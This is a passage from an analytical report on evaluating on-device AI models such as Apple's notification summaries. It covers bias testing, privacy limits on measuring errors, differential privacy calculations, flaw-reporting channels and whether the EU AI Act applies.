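A more serious difficulty is that AI Forensics did not test the feature that writes notification summaries. However, Apple's *What's new in iOS 27* describes the developer interface as giving direct access to "the same on-device model that powers Apple Intelligence", so if the bias comes from the shared weights, it could well appear in Apple's own features. AI Forensics argues that it does appear there, and that personal and professional messages remained exposed to it after Apple suspended news summaries.

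But Google's adapter and settings improved on its base model's summaries, and Apple's own instructions and adapter could reduce the problem too. They could also make it worse, because a notification has room for only a few words, and "one of two clients tested positive, unclear which" takes more words than naming a client. The study can't show which effect is larger.

The test closely matches what users of other companies' messaging apps might see, as AppleInsider suggests, but only if those apps use the developer interface to write their own summaries. When Apple's notification feature summarizes their alerts, it uses Apple's instructions and adapter.

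Apple seems not to have replied publicly to the study. The closest it has come to stating a position is in its 2024 post about its first system models, where it promised to "work continuously to avoid perpetuating stereotypes and systemic biases". Apple could support that aim by running AI Forensics' texts through the finished feature and publishing the counts.

The results also predate the model changes in version 26.4 and iOS 27, so only a new test can show whether Apple's current models do better or worse.

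### A test on real phones

A tester can settle much of this by sending texts to a real iPhone as messages, running the same texts through the developer interface on that phone, and comparing the two summaries of each text.

On the iPhone 17 Pro Max, the developer interface uses AFM 3 Core Advanced, but it is unclear whether notification summaries use the same model. Testing on an iPhone that can run only the smaller AFM 3 Core avoids this uncertainty. The tester should not update the phone between the two runs.

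Each ambiguous text should be tested alongside two variants. The first reverses the order of the two people, because a model that always picks the first person mentioned would otherwise look biased whenever the stereotyped person came first. The second states which person the fact concerns. If the summary still names the wrong person, ambiguity isn't the cause. If the summaries of both the ambiguous text and this explicit variant omit the fact, the model has avoided a stereotype only by being uninformative. The test set should also include ordinary messages about deliveries, appointments and family plans, to show how the feature performs on texts that weren't designed to cause errors.

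On the developer side, the tester should try at least two sets of instructions, one that asks only for a summary and one that also limits the summary to the length of a notification. If the length limit alone brings the results close to the real feature's, length probably explains much of the difference. If a gap remains, Apple's adapter or the details of its instructions are more likely causes.

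Testing on real phones is slow, so the tester has to limit the number of messages. At one minute per message, repeating all 8,000 summaries of the ethnicity test would take 133 hours. Sending each version of each of the 200 stories once would take about 13 hours. The tester can also send a few stories ten times to measure how much the summaries vary.

*Exploring Apple Intelligence Artifacts in iOS* (2026) describes a forensic examiner's search for Apple Intelligence data in a copy of an iPhone's file system. If a phone stores its notification summaries, a tester could use the same approach to read them from a test device, which could be easier than photographing the screen. The tester would first have to check that the stored text matched what the phone displayed.

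The phone won't summarize every text, and it may skip some kinds more often than others. The tester should report how many texts the phone skipped in each group and compare the two routes only on texts that both summarized. Two graders should mark each summary without knowing which route produced it. It also helps to have people summarize the same texts at the same length, to see how the phone compares with them. If they too mention that someone is Asian more often than that someone is white, the model may be reproducing a human habit, though that wouldn't excuse the slant.

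Suppose 400 ambiguous social scenarios get a summary by both routes, with these results.

| | Feature: no invented link | Feature: invented link |
|---|---|---|
| Developer interface: no invented link | 326 | 14 |
| Developer interface: invented link | 38 | 22 |

The developer interface invented links in 60 texts (15 percent) and the feature in 36 (9 percent). The routes disagreed on 52 texts. In 38 of these only the developer interface invented a link, and in 14 only the feature did. The paired test used earlier for updates gives a p-value of about 0.001. The feature's rate is 6 percentage points lower (95 percent confidence interval roughly 2.5 to 9.5). Both sides would then be partly right, because the developer interface would have overstated the feature's error rate by two-thirds, but Apple's own summaries would still have invented a link in one out of eleven ambiguous texts.

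If the two routes instead failed at nearly the same rate and usually on the same texts, testers could search for problems through the developer interface, which is much faster, and confirm a sample on the phone. They would need to repeat the comparison after each system update and run it separately for emails, single messages and groups of notifications, since Apple may use different instructions for each.

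## What privacy protection hides from evaluators

Tests on real phones can show how often a model gets a certain kind of text wrong, but not how often people receive texts of that kind. The maker of a cloud chatbot can find out how often each kind of conversation occurs. According to *Urania* (2025), researchers have studied more than four million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude using Clio, a system that summarizes conversations without their private details and groups them by topic. No outsider has anything similar for a system model. Often the vendor doesn't either, because the protections that keep users' messages private also hide the model's mistakes.

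### What each protection hides

AICore keeps no record of inputs or outputs, so Google has nothing to look up after a complaint. AICore also has no direct internet connection. It downloads through a separate open-source app and can exchange data with only a few other system packages. Changing which packages are allowed takes a full Android update.

Android's Private Compute Core is a protected area for sensitive data. Its isolation prevents a keyboard that suggests replies from seeing the conversation, so a tester who controls the keyboard can't compare a suggested reply with the messages that produced it.

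Apple says it doesn't train its models on users' private data or on their interactions with its features. This doesn't rule out collecting the data for other purposes, but Apple states in its September 2026 privacy notice that it can't access what Private Cloud Compute processes and that the servers keep none of it. For each request, Apple may record limited details such as the approximate size, the feature used and the time taken. It can therefore count how often people use a server feature, but not how often the answers are harmful.

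*Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) describes the same problem at Google. Developers can know that a model is running on people's phones without knowing whether it handles new slang poorly in one region, or whether people ignore its suggested replies because the replies are correct but socially awkward.

### Identical test results, different harm

How much harm a feature does depends on what people use it for. If s₁ is the share of uses that fall into situation 1, and f₁ is the failure rate in that situation, the overall failure rate is

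H = s₁f₁ + s₂f₂ + … + sₙfₙ.

Tests can measure how often a model fails on each kind of input, but how common each kind is depends on real use. Suppose a tester measures how often notification summaries are seriously wrong for three kinds of message, and two groups of people receive those kinds in different proportions.

| Kind of message | Failure rate | Share for group A | Share for group B |
|---|---|---|---|
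| Delivery and appointment notices | 0.1% | 80% | 30% |
| Short personal messages | 0.5% | 15% | 40% |
| Long group chats | 2% | 5% | 30% |
| **Overall failure rate** | | **0.255%** | **0.83%** |

With the same model and the same test results, group A would get 2,550 bad summaries per million and group B would get 8,300. A tester who averaged the three failure rates would report 0.87 percent, which is close to group B's rate but more than three times group A's.

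The formula leaves out any situation the tester didn't think of. It also counts every failure equally unless the tester gives each situation a severity score. Many published results, including those of AI Forensics, include failure rates but not shares.

### Synthetic messages, volunteers and complaints

The easiest substitute for real messages is synthetic ones, written by the tester or a language model. They put nobody's privacy at risk and work well for measuring how often a model fails in a known situation. They can't be used to measure how common each kind of message is in real use, because the tester decides how many of each to write. They are also likely to be too tidy, since real messages contain typos, private jokes and replies to something from last week. Lagzdin and Ramage (2025) acknowledge in *Toward provably private insights into AI use* that synthetic data may not accurately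 represent real use.

The tester can use a survey to estimate roughly what share of notifications each kind makes up. A few hundred phone owners could sort their last 50 notifications by kind and send only the counts.

Volunteers can donate real messages along with the summaries. For requests sent to Private Cloud Compute, they can use a report that Apple lets Mac users export, which covers the last 15 minutes or seven days. iPhones have a similar report. The reports leave out requests that the device handled itself, which may be why 9to5Mac staff found theirs empty. For on-device features, volunteers would have to copy the text or take screenshots.

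People who volunteer may differ from people who don't. If 10 percent of phone owners often get messages about a serious illness, and they are half as likely as others to volunteer, they will make up 5.3 percent of the volunteers, and the test will understate the share of such messages by almost half. Volunteers may also remove embarrassing messages before taking part, and a safety filter may handle those messages worst.

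Donated messages also contain the words of people who never agreed to take part. Volunteers can protect these people by comparing each summary with its source themselves and sending the tester only a verdict, but then the tester can't check it.

User feedback goes to the vendor and covers only the errors people notice. Suppose a feature produces 1,000 absurd summaries and 10,000 that are false but plausible. If people report 5 percent of the absurd ones and 0.1 percent of the plausible ones, the vendor will receive 50 reports of absurd summaries and 10 of plausible ones. Absurd errors will look five times as common as plausible ones when they are a tenth as common. Feedback is a good way to discover new kinds of failure, but it can't be used to measure how often they occur.

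### Statistics with added noise

A vendor can also collect statistics from many phones and add random noise, so that the results reveal little about any one person. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much they reveal. Take any two sets of data that differ in only one person's contribution. A method is differentially private at level ε (epsilon) if, for every set of possible results S,

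Pr(result in S, from the first data) ≤ e^ε × Pr(result in S, from the second data).

When ε is small, the results are almost equally likely whatever that person contributed.

Randomized response is a simple way to achieve this. Suppose each phone has a yes-or-no verdict on whether its last summary was harmful. The phone simulates a coin toss. On heads, it sends the true verdict. On tails, it tosses again and sends "yes" for heads or "no" for tails. A phone with a harmful summary therefore sends "yes" three-quarters of the time, and any other phone does so a quarter of the time. The first probability is three times the second, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1.

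The vendor can't trust any single answer but can still estimate the overall rate. If the true harm rate is p, the expected share of yes answers is

q = ¾p + ¼(1 − p) = ¼ + p/2,

so the vendor can estimate p as 2q − ½. If 0.1 percent of summaries are harmful, q is 25.05 percent.

The noise makes this estimate much less precise. Its variance is 4q(1 − q)/n, where n is the number of reports. Suppose the vendor wants a standard error of 0.02 percentage points, which would give a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.06 to 0.14 percent. The number of reports it needs is

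n = 4 × 0.2505 × 0.7495 / 0.0002² ≈ 18.8 million.

Without noise, it would need

n = 0.001 × 0.999 / 0.0002² ≈ 25,000.

The noise therefore multiplies the number of reports needed by about 750. The vendor is looking for some 9,400 extra yes answers among 4.7 million. A company with hundreds of millions of phones can collect enough reports, but it would need another 18.8 million for each language or feature it wanted to measure separately. An outside evaluator with 500 volunteers would get a standard error of 3.9 percentage points, which is far too large to measure a rate of 0.1 percent.

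*Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) explains that adding noise only once, to the total, reduces accuracy much less than adding it on every phone. With the same ε and a standard kind of noise (Laplace noise), the vendor in this example would need about 26,500 reports. But the true answers have to reach the system that adds the noise, so users must trust that system.

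Both methods also need a reliable way to judge whether each summary is harmful, probably using another AI model. If 0.1 percent of summaries were harmful, and that model caught all of them but also wrongly flagged 1 percent of the harmless ones, the measured rate would be about 1.1 percent, 11 times the true rate.

### How Apple and Google use these statistics

Apple adds noise to the data on the device and removes device identifiers, according to Apple's *Differential Privacy Overview*. Only people who agree to share analytics take part. Apple uses this method for Genmoji, the custom emoji that people create by describing them. It polls randomly chosen phones to check whether a particular fragment of a prompt has been used on them. A phone may send the true result, a different fragment picked at random, or a report of no match. Apple sets the noise so that a term stays hidden unless hundreds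 of people use it. Common types of prompt, such as "dinosaur in a cowboy hat", then help Apple test its models on what people ask for. Apple also planned to use the method for other features, including Writing Tools.

This doesn't work for whole emails, so Apple has another method:

1. Apple generates a large set of synthetic emails, such as an invitation to play tennis.
2. It converts each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that captures features such as language, topic and length.
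3. It sends the embeddings to a small number of phones whose owners share analytics.
4. Each phone compares them with a few recent emails and sends back a noisy signal showing which synthetic email is closest.
5. Apple finds out which synthetic emails the phones chose most often, and can write variations on them for another round.

Apple can use the resulting synthetic emails to train and test its summaries. They should represent common topics better than a tester's guesses would, but even the closest synthetic email may be unlike the real one. Hiding rare content protects people with unusual messages, but it also makes the test emails least likely to include the unusual messages on which a model might fail. Apple doesn't appear to have published the mix of topics it found, so outsiders can't use it in their own tests.

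Google has come closer to counting errors. Its Recorder app for Pixel phones, which uses Gemini Nano for summaries, uploads encrypted transcripts from people who have turned on the "Improve for everyone" setting. On the server, a Gemma model sorts the transcripts by topic inside a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of the computer whose contents Google can't read. Google receives only the totals, with noise added at an ε of 1. Lagzdin and Ramage write that a model in the same environment could grade the accuracy of Recorder's summaries, but the example they published shows only topics and gives no error rate.

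The strength of the privacy guarantee depends on what counts as one contribution. Lagzdin and Ramage describe the guarantee as covering each user, while Cheu and colleagues say it covers each upload. These are the same only if each person uploads once. If someone uploaded three times, that person's total ε could be as high as 3, and their data could make a result about 20 times as likely instead of 2.7 times. Cheu and colleagues also acknowledge that the system doesn't yet prevent leaks through side channels, such as the length of the encrypted data.

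In May 2026, Gascón and Raykova described a newer version that adds up encrypted reports, so no server decrypts an individual report. Google plans to use it to measure how well SafetyCore, an Android service that helps protect people from unwanted content, detects real threats.

The topic totals from Recorder are the shares in the formula for H. If Google published such totals for message summaries, outside evaluators could multiply them by the failure rates they measured themselves, without seeing anyone's messages.

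### What Private Cloud Compute lets outsiders verify

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that each request to Apple's servers goes through another company's relay, which hides the phone's internet address. The phone checks that certain servers run software on a public list, then encrypts the request so that only those servers can read it. The servers have no general logging system, and Apple's staff cannot access them remotely.

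Outsiders can check much of this. Apple promised to publish every version of the software its servers run and to record a fingerprint of the code in a log that nobody can secretly alter. According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, researchers can also run the software on a Mac, read the source code of some key components, and earn up to $1 million for finding a flaw. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (July 2026) reported that a researcher had received $150,000 for one, so researchers do find real problems this way. Apple also commissioned an independent audit, but it covers only the controls on how Apple sets up the servers.

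Until June 2026, Private Cloud Compute ran only on Apple chips in Apple's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that the most demanding tasks now run on Nvidia chips in Google's data centres, alongside Intel processors and a Google security chip. Apple devices still accept only software that Apple has approved.

The extension makes users depend on hardware from more companies. To guard against tampering, Apple keeps a permanent record of the Google hardware it uses. The software checks for parts that could leak user data rely on at least two independent suppliers. Apple introduced these protections gradually during the summer preview, so an inspection in June would not have covered the finished system. Apple promised to publish the software, give researchers access to live servers, and update its security guide later in the year.

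A privacy system can work as intended and still deliver a dangerous answer. Suppose a patient asks an iPhone to summarize a doctor's letter. The phone confirms that the server is running approved software, then sends the letter. The model writes "stop taking the tablets" where the letter says to continue, and the server returns the summary and deletes everything. Apple has kept all its privacy promises, but the patient may stop taking a necessary medicine. Because the server has deleted its copies, only the patient has evidence of the error.

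Apple's research tools don't fill this gap. The software that researchers run on a Mac uses "demonstration models", whose answers may differ from those of the models the public uses. Apple's reward programme has categories for exposed data and compromised servers, but not for harmful answers. The public log can still help with safety testing, because testers can see from a new entry that the server software has changed and that they may need to repeat a test.

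Help Net Security's *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (2026) reports that Google plans to add encrypted memory to Private AI Compute, its counterpart to Apple's system. Only the user's own devices could unlock that memory. This could make testing harder, because an assistant that has stored a year of information about its user may answer differently from one on a tester's new account.

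### Can rewriting hide how someone feels?

Apple's protections don't cover a message after the user sends it, and the recipient can analyze it with an AI model. *Evaluating Apple Intelligence's Writing Tools for Privacy* tested whether rewriting a text with Apple's tools makes the writer's emotions harder to detect. The study didn't test whether rewriting hides other personal traits, such as age or sex.

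The researchers used two public datasets, one of Twitter messages labelled with six emotions and one of everyday conversations with seven labels. They chose 40 texts for each emotion and ran every text through four rewriting options by hand, because Apple offered no programming access to the tools. They then tested how well seven AI models could identify the emotion. Five were fairly small models they had trained for this task (BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa, DistilBERT and Flan-T5). The other two, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, received only a prompt.

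The table shows how often the five trained models were right about the Twitter messages, on average.

| Emotion | Original | Rewrite | Professional | Friendly | Concise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 97% | 68% | 41% | 45% | 87% |
| Sadness | 99% | 73% | 50% | 54% | 78% |
| Love | 98% | 51% | 39% | 36% | 67% |
| Joy | 94% | 79% | 79% | 74% | 82% |
| Fear | 98% | 81% | 56% | 52% | 85% |
| Surprise | 100% | 54% | 26% | 37% | 56% |

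The Professional and Friendly options hid emotions best, and Concise hid them least. Joy usually remained easy to detect. Results were less consistent in the conversations, where, for example, Professional hid anger well but did little to hide disgust.

The real protection is probably weaker than these figures suggest. The researchers drew some of the test messages from the data they had used for training, so the five models had probably seen some of the originals, which would exaggerate the drop after rewriting. None of the models had trained on text rewritten by Apple's tools, but a determined snoop could train one on such text. The results for GPT-4o are also doubtful. Its accuracy on angry Twitter messages was exactly 13.5 percent after each of the four options, and no whole number of texts out of 40 gives that percentage.

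Some rewrites hid the emotion by changing what the writer had said. The Friendly rewrite turned "I didn't feel humiliated" into "I didn't feel humiliated, I felt embarrassed." The Professional rewrite replaced another writer's unexplained abbreviation, "MMF", with a statement that the writer had a strong desire to masturbate. A test that measured only how well the tools hid emotions would miss both errors. Accuracy could matter more than emotional privacy to a user who sent the second rewrite to a colleague without reading it.

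### Whether to keep records

Apple argues against logging because companies find it hard to keep logs safe and outsiders find it hard to check whether they do. A software update can accidentally start recording sensitive data. An engineer fixing a fault may copy thousands of requests, and criminals try to steal the passwords of staff with access. If the data stays on people's phones, there is no central store to attack.

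Records on the device also carry risks. Chung and Badhe point out that an abuser who shares a device with a victim could search an assistant's history, and that journalists, clinicians and lawyers might have to hand theirs over. Chung and Badhe want audit logs, but warn that the logs need strict limits on what they contain, who can read them and how long they last.

The argument for keeping some records is that users also suffer when nobody counts the model's mistakes. An audit doesn't need a full log of what people write. The event record that Chung and Badhe propose leaves out messages, and Apple already collects the feature, size and duration of server requests. If Apple also recorded whether each request led to an answer, a refusal or a filter block, it could publish block rates for every feature. Even this would reveal a little, because a block for self-harm hints at what the person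 wrote. Apple would therefore need to add noise or leave out small groups.

Counting false or harmful answers is harder, because someone has to compare the answer with its source. A phone could occasionally pick a summary at random, show it next to the original message, and ask the user whether the summary is accurate. Only the user's verdict would leave the phone, and the phone wouldn't have to store the text for this. Users would check summaries that seemed fine as well as absurd ones, which avoids the main flaw of ordinary feedback. Measuring an error rate of 0.1 percent with the precision calculated earlier would take about 25,000 honest answers, or slightly more if the vendor added noise to the total. People who ignored the question could differ from those who answered, so the vendor would also have to publish the response rate.

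## Reporting flaws and what the law can require

An evaluator who finds that a phone's summaries invent facts about people has no obvious place to report it. Apple, Google and Microsoft all run programs for reporting security flaws, but false or biased output rarely qualifies. An app developer can use a feedback form but may never learn what happened to the report. Otherwise, the evaluator can go to the press, whose complaints led Apple to suspend its news summaries, or, in Europe, to regulators with new powers over general-purpose models.

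### Apple's answer to the census authors

Apple pays for reports of exploitable security bugs that could threaten real users. A report must give numbered steps that reproduce the problem and explain which protection the attacker bypasses. Apple resolves most reports within 90 days. If someone repeatedly sends ineligible reports, Apple may stop processing their reports for 180 days, and more than two such pauses can lead to permanent removal from the program. eSecurity Planet's *Apple Caps Open Bug-Bounty Reports After Surge in Unvalidated AI Findings* also describes a limit on how many open reports one researcher can have. A tester who files ten findings about bias as security bugs could therefore be unable to report a real security bug promptly.

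Apple's *Terms and Conditions* give the program's participants some legal protection. They don't breach Apple's software licence if they decompile or modify its software in good-faith research and intend to report the result to Apple. The exemption lists copying, reverse engineering and similar acts but not prompting for harmful content, so the ban on such prompting probably still applies.

Agyemang and colleagues sent Apple three reports from their census of its smaller models. In the first, an app that loaded Apple's hand-gesture model through a public interface crashed in all four attempts on an iPad Pro. The other two were about internal details left in the model files, namely build identifiers and a storage location's address. Apple reproduced the crash but declined all three reports. It replied that the fault "only crashes your own application process" and does not cross a security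 boundary.

A security boundary separates what a party may do from what it may not, such as reading another app's data. An app that crashes itself has not crossed that boundary, and Agyemang and colleagues agree with Apple's decision. The crash would have mattered more if a stranger could have triggered it in a system service by sending a video. They looked for a way to do this and did not find one. The service that analyzes photos and videos ran for 13.7 hours on an updated device without crashing.

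They held back another finding because they expected the same answer. Apple's message filters had labelled eight or nine of ten invented phishing messages as "transactional", a label meant for messages about orders, reminders and finances. Ten messages are too few to estimate a rate, and the label may not decide where a message appears. But if the result held in a larger test, it would matter more to most iPhone owners than the crash, and Apple's security program would still be the wrong place to report it.

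### Why false and biased output fits even less well

AI Forensics found that Apple's model invented a link between a person and a fact in 15 percent of ambiguous scenarios, without an attacker or a broken protection. Because the error appears only some of the time, an engineer who tries one example may get a good summary and close the report. There is no faulty line of code to correct, so Apple would have to retrain the model or change the instructions around it, then measure the rate again.

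Most companies' rules reflect this. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. Of these companies, 36 percent had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities, and only 18 percent mentioned AI problems. The table shows how often the policies explicitly accepted or excluded some of these problems.

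| Problem | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without authorization | 8 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (made-up facts) | 1 | 6 |

The counts are small, but they show a clear pattern in which companies accept problems that resemble ordinary security flaws and tend to exclude problems with what the model writes. Companies say, among other reasons, that the behaviour is expected, that nobody can reproduce it reliably, and that no patch would fix it.

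Microsoft is more open to such reports. It investigates some problems with AI content, without rating their severity, and its list of these problems includes unequal treatment of demographic groups. A tester who found that a Windows rewriting tool gave women's job applications a meeker tone could report it. The list includes false content only if someone created it to deceive or manipulate, which seems to exclude an accidental error in a summary.

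Google asks people to report problems with content through the feedback button in the product, because the button captures details its safety teams need, such as the model version (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025, *How we're securing the AI frontier*). This makes sense for a chatbot but works less well for Gemini Nano inside another company's app, where any feedback button belongs to the app's developer and AICore keeps no record of the request.

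In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026), Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's feedback tools. They could flag a particular answer as unsafe, but they got no acknowledgement and couldn't track the report. They also couldn't describe a method of attack. An evaluator who had measured a failure rate across 500 summaries would have the same difficulty reporting it.

It is unclear how Google's bug bounty program treats prompt injection. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reported that such attacks were out of scope, while a later survey of reporting systems found that Google accepts three of its four categories of prompt attack. Someone who has made a phone act on a stranger's instructions should check the current rules and describe what the phone did, since an unauthorized payment looks much more like a security flaw than a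 strange summary does.

### A shared channel for AI flaws

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a paper by researchers from Stanford, MIT and other institutions, proposed a flaw-reporting system designed for AI. According to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), the system would include a standard report form with rules for good-faith testing, legal protection for testers, and a central body that would pass each report to every affected company and track the response. Reports would be shared this way because flaws often transfer between models. A weakness in Gemma 4, for example, might also exist in Gemini Nano 4 and in any app built on either.

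Some of the same researchers have since built a form for reporting AI flaws. For *FLARE-AI* (2026), Longpre, Zhu and colleagues surveyed 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts. Only three of the systems allowed anonymous reports, and the number of fields ranged from 7 to 53. The new form has six required fields and up to 30 in all. It accepts reports of false and biased output as well as security flaws, and produces a file that software can sort and forward.

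So far, the reporting form works better than the delivery of reports. When the system opened on July 1, 2026, it could send reports to only a few organizations, as Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) explain in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic helped develop it. Apple and Microsoft were not consulted, and the survey did not cover their reporting systems. A tester can still send a report about Apple's summaries to a public database of AI incidents, but has to contact Apple separately.

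Companies have also widened their own programs since the proposal. Google started a dedicated reward program for AI flaws in October 2025. OpenAI now accepts reports of safety problems that aren't security vulnerabilities, although, according to Infosecurity Magazine, it excludes jailbreaks that produce only rude language or easily found information. Neither change gives testers of system models a proper way to report false or biased output. Some programs also require strict confidentiality agreements. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Anthropic's, which bars participants from disclosing even fixed jailbreaks without consent, so evaluators who intend to publish should read the terms before they join.

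### What a good report contains

The developers Longpre and colleagues consulted wanted to know which model and version the tester used, how the tester accessed it, and where the tester was. Most forms have a field only for the model's name. The developers also wanted to know whether the finding was already public, because that affects how quickly they have to act.

A report of false or biased output also needs counts and a comparison, since one bad example proves only that the failure can happen. The table shows what a tester could send Apple after the imaginary test of 400 ambiguous messages described earlier.

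| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Feature and model | Notification summaries of single messages, on an iPhone 16 with AFM 3 Core |
| Version and place | Full iOS build number, language, region and dates |
| Expected result | A summary that leaves open which of two people a fact concerns |
| Actual result | One person named without basis in 36 of 400 texts (9 percent; 95 percent confidence interval about 7 to 12) |
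| Steps | Numbered instructions for one message, with all 400 texts and summaries attached |
| Repeatability | Ten of the failed texts, sent ten times each, with the number of failures for each text |
| Comparison | The same texts with the right person stated; the same texts through the developer interface |
| Standard broken | Apple's published aim of avoiding stereotypes and systemic biases |
| Who could suffer | The person wrongly named, who may not own an iPhone |
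| Attacker needed | No |
| Also affected | Possibly other companies' apps that use the same model |
| Publication | Not yet public; planned date given |

An engineer can start with the ten repeated texts, which are most likely to show the fault on the first attempt. Apple can then use the full set to measure whether a change has helped.

How long to wait before publishing depends on the flaw. Publishing the details of a working injection attack could help criminals, so it is reasonable to wait until the vendor has a fix. A report of biased summaries offers an attacker very little, and people who rely on the summaries benefit from an early warning, so a short period for the vendor to check the facts is usually enough.

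Possessing or sending sexual material that involves children can be a crime, even if a model generated it and the tester intends to report it. Microsoft's security team cannot accept such reports and directs people to a separate form. A tester who encounters this material should stop and get legal advice.

### Does the EU AI Act cover a model this small?

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on providers of general-purpose AI models. In July 2025, the European Commission published guidance on which companies this covers (Skadden, 2025). As a guideline, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model that can do only one narrow task may fall outside the definition even if it exceeds that threshold.

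The Act sets a second threshold at 10²⁵ operations. Above it, the law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", and its provider has much heavier duties.

Training a model takes roughly

6 × parameters × training tokens

operations. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 3 billion parameters therefore reaches 10²³ after

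10²³ / (6 × 3 × 10⁹) ≈ 5.6 × 10¹²,

or 5.6 trillion tokens. The table gives the same calculation for the main system models. For AFM 3 Core Advanced it uses the largest number of parameters that are active at once.

| Model | Parameters used | Tokens to reach 10²³ | Tokens to reach 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aion Instruct | 2.3 billion | 7.2 trillion | 720 trillion |
| AFM 3 Core | 3 billion | 5.6 trillion | 560 trillion |
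| Phi Silica | 3.8 billion | 4.4 trillion | 440 trillion |
| Gemini Nano 4 Full | 4 billion (effective) | 4.2 trillion | 420 trillion |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced | 4 billion (active) | 4.2 trillion | 420 trillion |

Apple trained its 2025 on-device model on about 14 trillion tokens, which comes to 2.5 × 10²³ operations. That is two and a half times the first threshold and a fortieth of the second. The real total is somewhat higher because Apple repeated part of the training and also trained a larger teacher model, but the extra computation would have to be enormous to reach the second threshold.

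Apple doesn't seem to have published a token count for its current models. AFM 3 Core would fall below 10²³ only if Apple had used less than half as many tokens as in 2025, which is unlikely. The higher threshold, 10²⁵, is harder to rule out if Apple distilled the model from a very large Google model. The Act counts computation used to generate synthetic training data but doesn't mention distillation. If all the computation used to train the larger model counted, that alone could put a small model over 10²⁵.

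Most of the duties for models trained with less than 10²⁵ floating-point operations have little to do with safety testing. Linklaters' *EU AI Act General Purpose AI model rules now apply* summarizes them as disclosing information about training data and compliance with copyright law. Providers must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. Only providers of models with systemic risk must carry out adversarial testing, reduce the risks found and report serious incidents. The important legal question for an evaluator is therefore whether a system model can fall into that class.

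### Could reach alone make it a systemic risk?

According to The Decoder, AI Forensics' report on Apple's biased summaries suggests that the model might qualify because it works on hundreds of millions of devices.

The Act gives this argument some support. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold of 10²⁵ operations as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. The criteria include the number of users, and the Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the European market once it has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Apple opened its model to every app developer, so the model may well have that many, though nobody outside Apple can count them. Bias is also among the harms the Act covers, which include damage to fundamental rights.

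The definition of systemic risk is a serious obstacle because it covers only risks specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A 3-billion-parameter model that summarizes messages is far below that level. On this reading, wide reach can make a model's risk systemic only if the model is already powerful.

Apple would probably win a dispute about its on-device model on that ground, although the word "impact" in the rule on designation could support the opposite view. The Commission doesn't seem to have designated any model for its reach alone yet. Apple's server model AFM 3 Cloud Pro is a more plausible candidate because it could pass 10²⁵ operations, in which case no argument about reach would be needed. Apple doesn't appear to have published the figures needed to check this.

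### Which models the law covers now

The duties took effect on August 2, 2025, but models on the European market before that date have until August 2, 2027 to comply. AI Forensics wrote in February 2026 that Apple benefits from this transition period. That is true of Apple's first models but doubtful for the second generation, which Apple offered to developers in beta before the duties took effect and released to the public in September 2025.

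The period almost certainly doesn't cover the models Apple released in September 2026. The Commission treats a later version as the same model only if it builds on the same large initial training run. AFM 3 Core Advanced has a new design, which suggests a new run, and Apple would need to show otherwise to claim the extra year. Gemini Nano 4 and Aion Instruct are also too recent if they come from new training runs. Phi Silica was on PCs before the deadline, so it probably qualifies, but Microsoft plans to replace it before the period ends.

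Latham & Watkins' *Deciphering the EU AI Act* explains that the AI Act Omnibus, a package of amendments, extends the Act's deadlines for "high-risk" systems, a separate category for uses such as hiring and medical devices.

Google helped build Apple's models, but Apple is probably the provider that must comply, even if Google did much of the training. A provider is a company that develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, and Apple offers these models as Apple Foundation Models. Apple might not count as the provider if it merely adapted a model that Google had already released in Europe. As a guideline, the Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's model as a new provider only if the changes used more than a third as much computation as the original training.

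Companies can show that they comply by signing the Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments. Google and Microsoft signed in 2025. Apple had not signed by February 2026, according to AI Forensics, and there is no sign that it has since. A company that does not sign has to demonstrate compliance in another way, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Apple's signature would change little for testers of its on-device model, because the Code's safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

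### What the Commission can demand

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to request information from providers, demand access to their models and order recalls. Verdict reported that enforcement begins a year later for models in the transition period. The Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and it can ask for access to the source code and the developer interface. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

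The Commission could use these powers to answer questions that outsiders can't. It could ask Apple how much computation the company used to train AFM 3 Core and what it did to detect bias in the training data. With access to the model, the Commission's experts could run the same prompts with and without the safety filter. But the evaluation power exists to check compliance or investigate systemic risks. For an ordinary general-purpose model, the Commission would need a question about whether the provider had met one of its duties, and producing biased summaries doesn't in itself breach any of them.

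Outside researchers gain no right of access themselves, but they can read the summary of training content that each provider must publish. They can also take evidence to the Commission's scientific advisory panel, which can issue a formal alert about a model.

App developers have a stronger position, because a company that builds on a general-purpose model can file a complaint against the model's provider. Suppose a developer uses Apple's model to summarize medical letters and finds that it often invents details. If Apple's documentation did not warn of this, the developer could argue that Apple had failed to explain the model's limits. The developer's evaluator could supply failure rates, which would be much more convincing than a few screenshots.

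### Other laws

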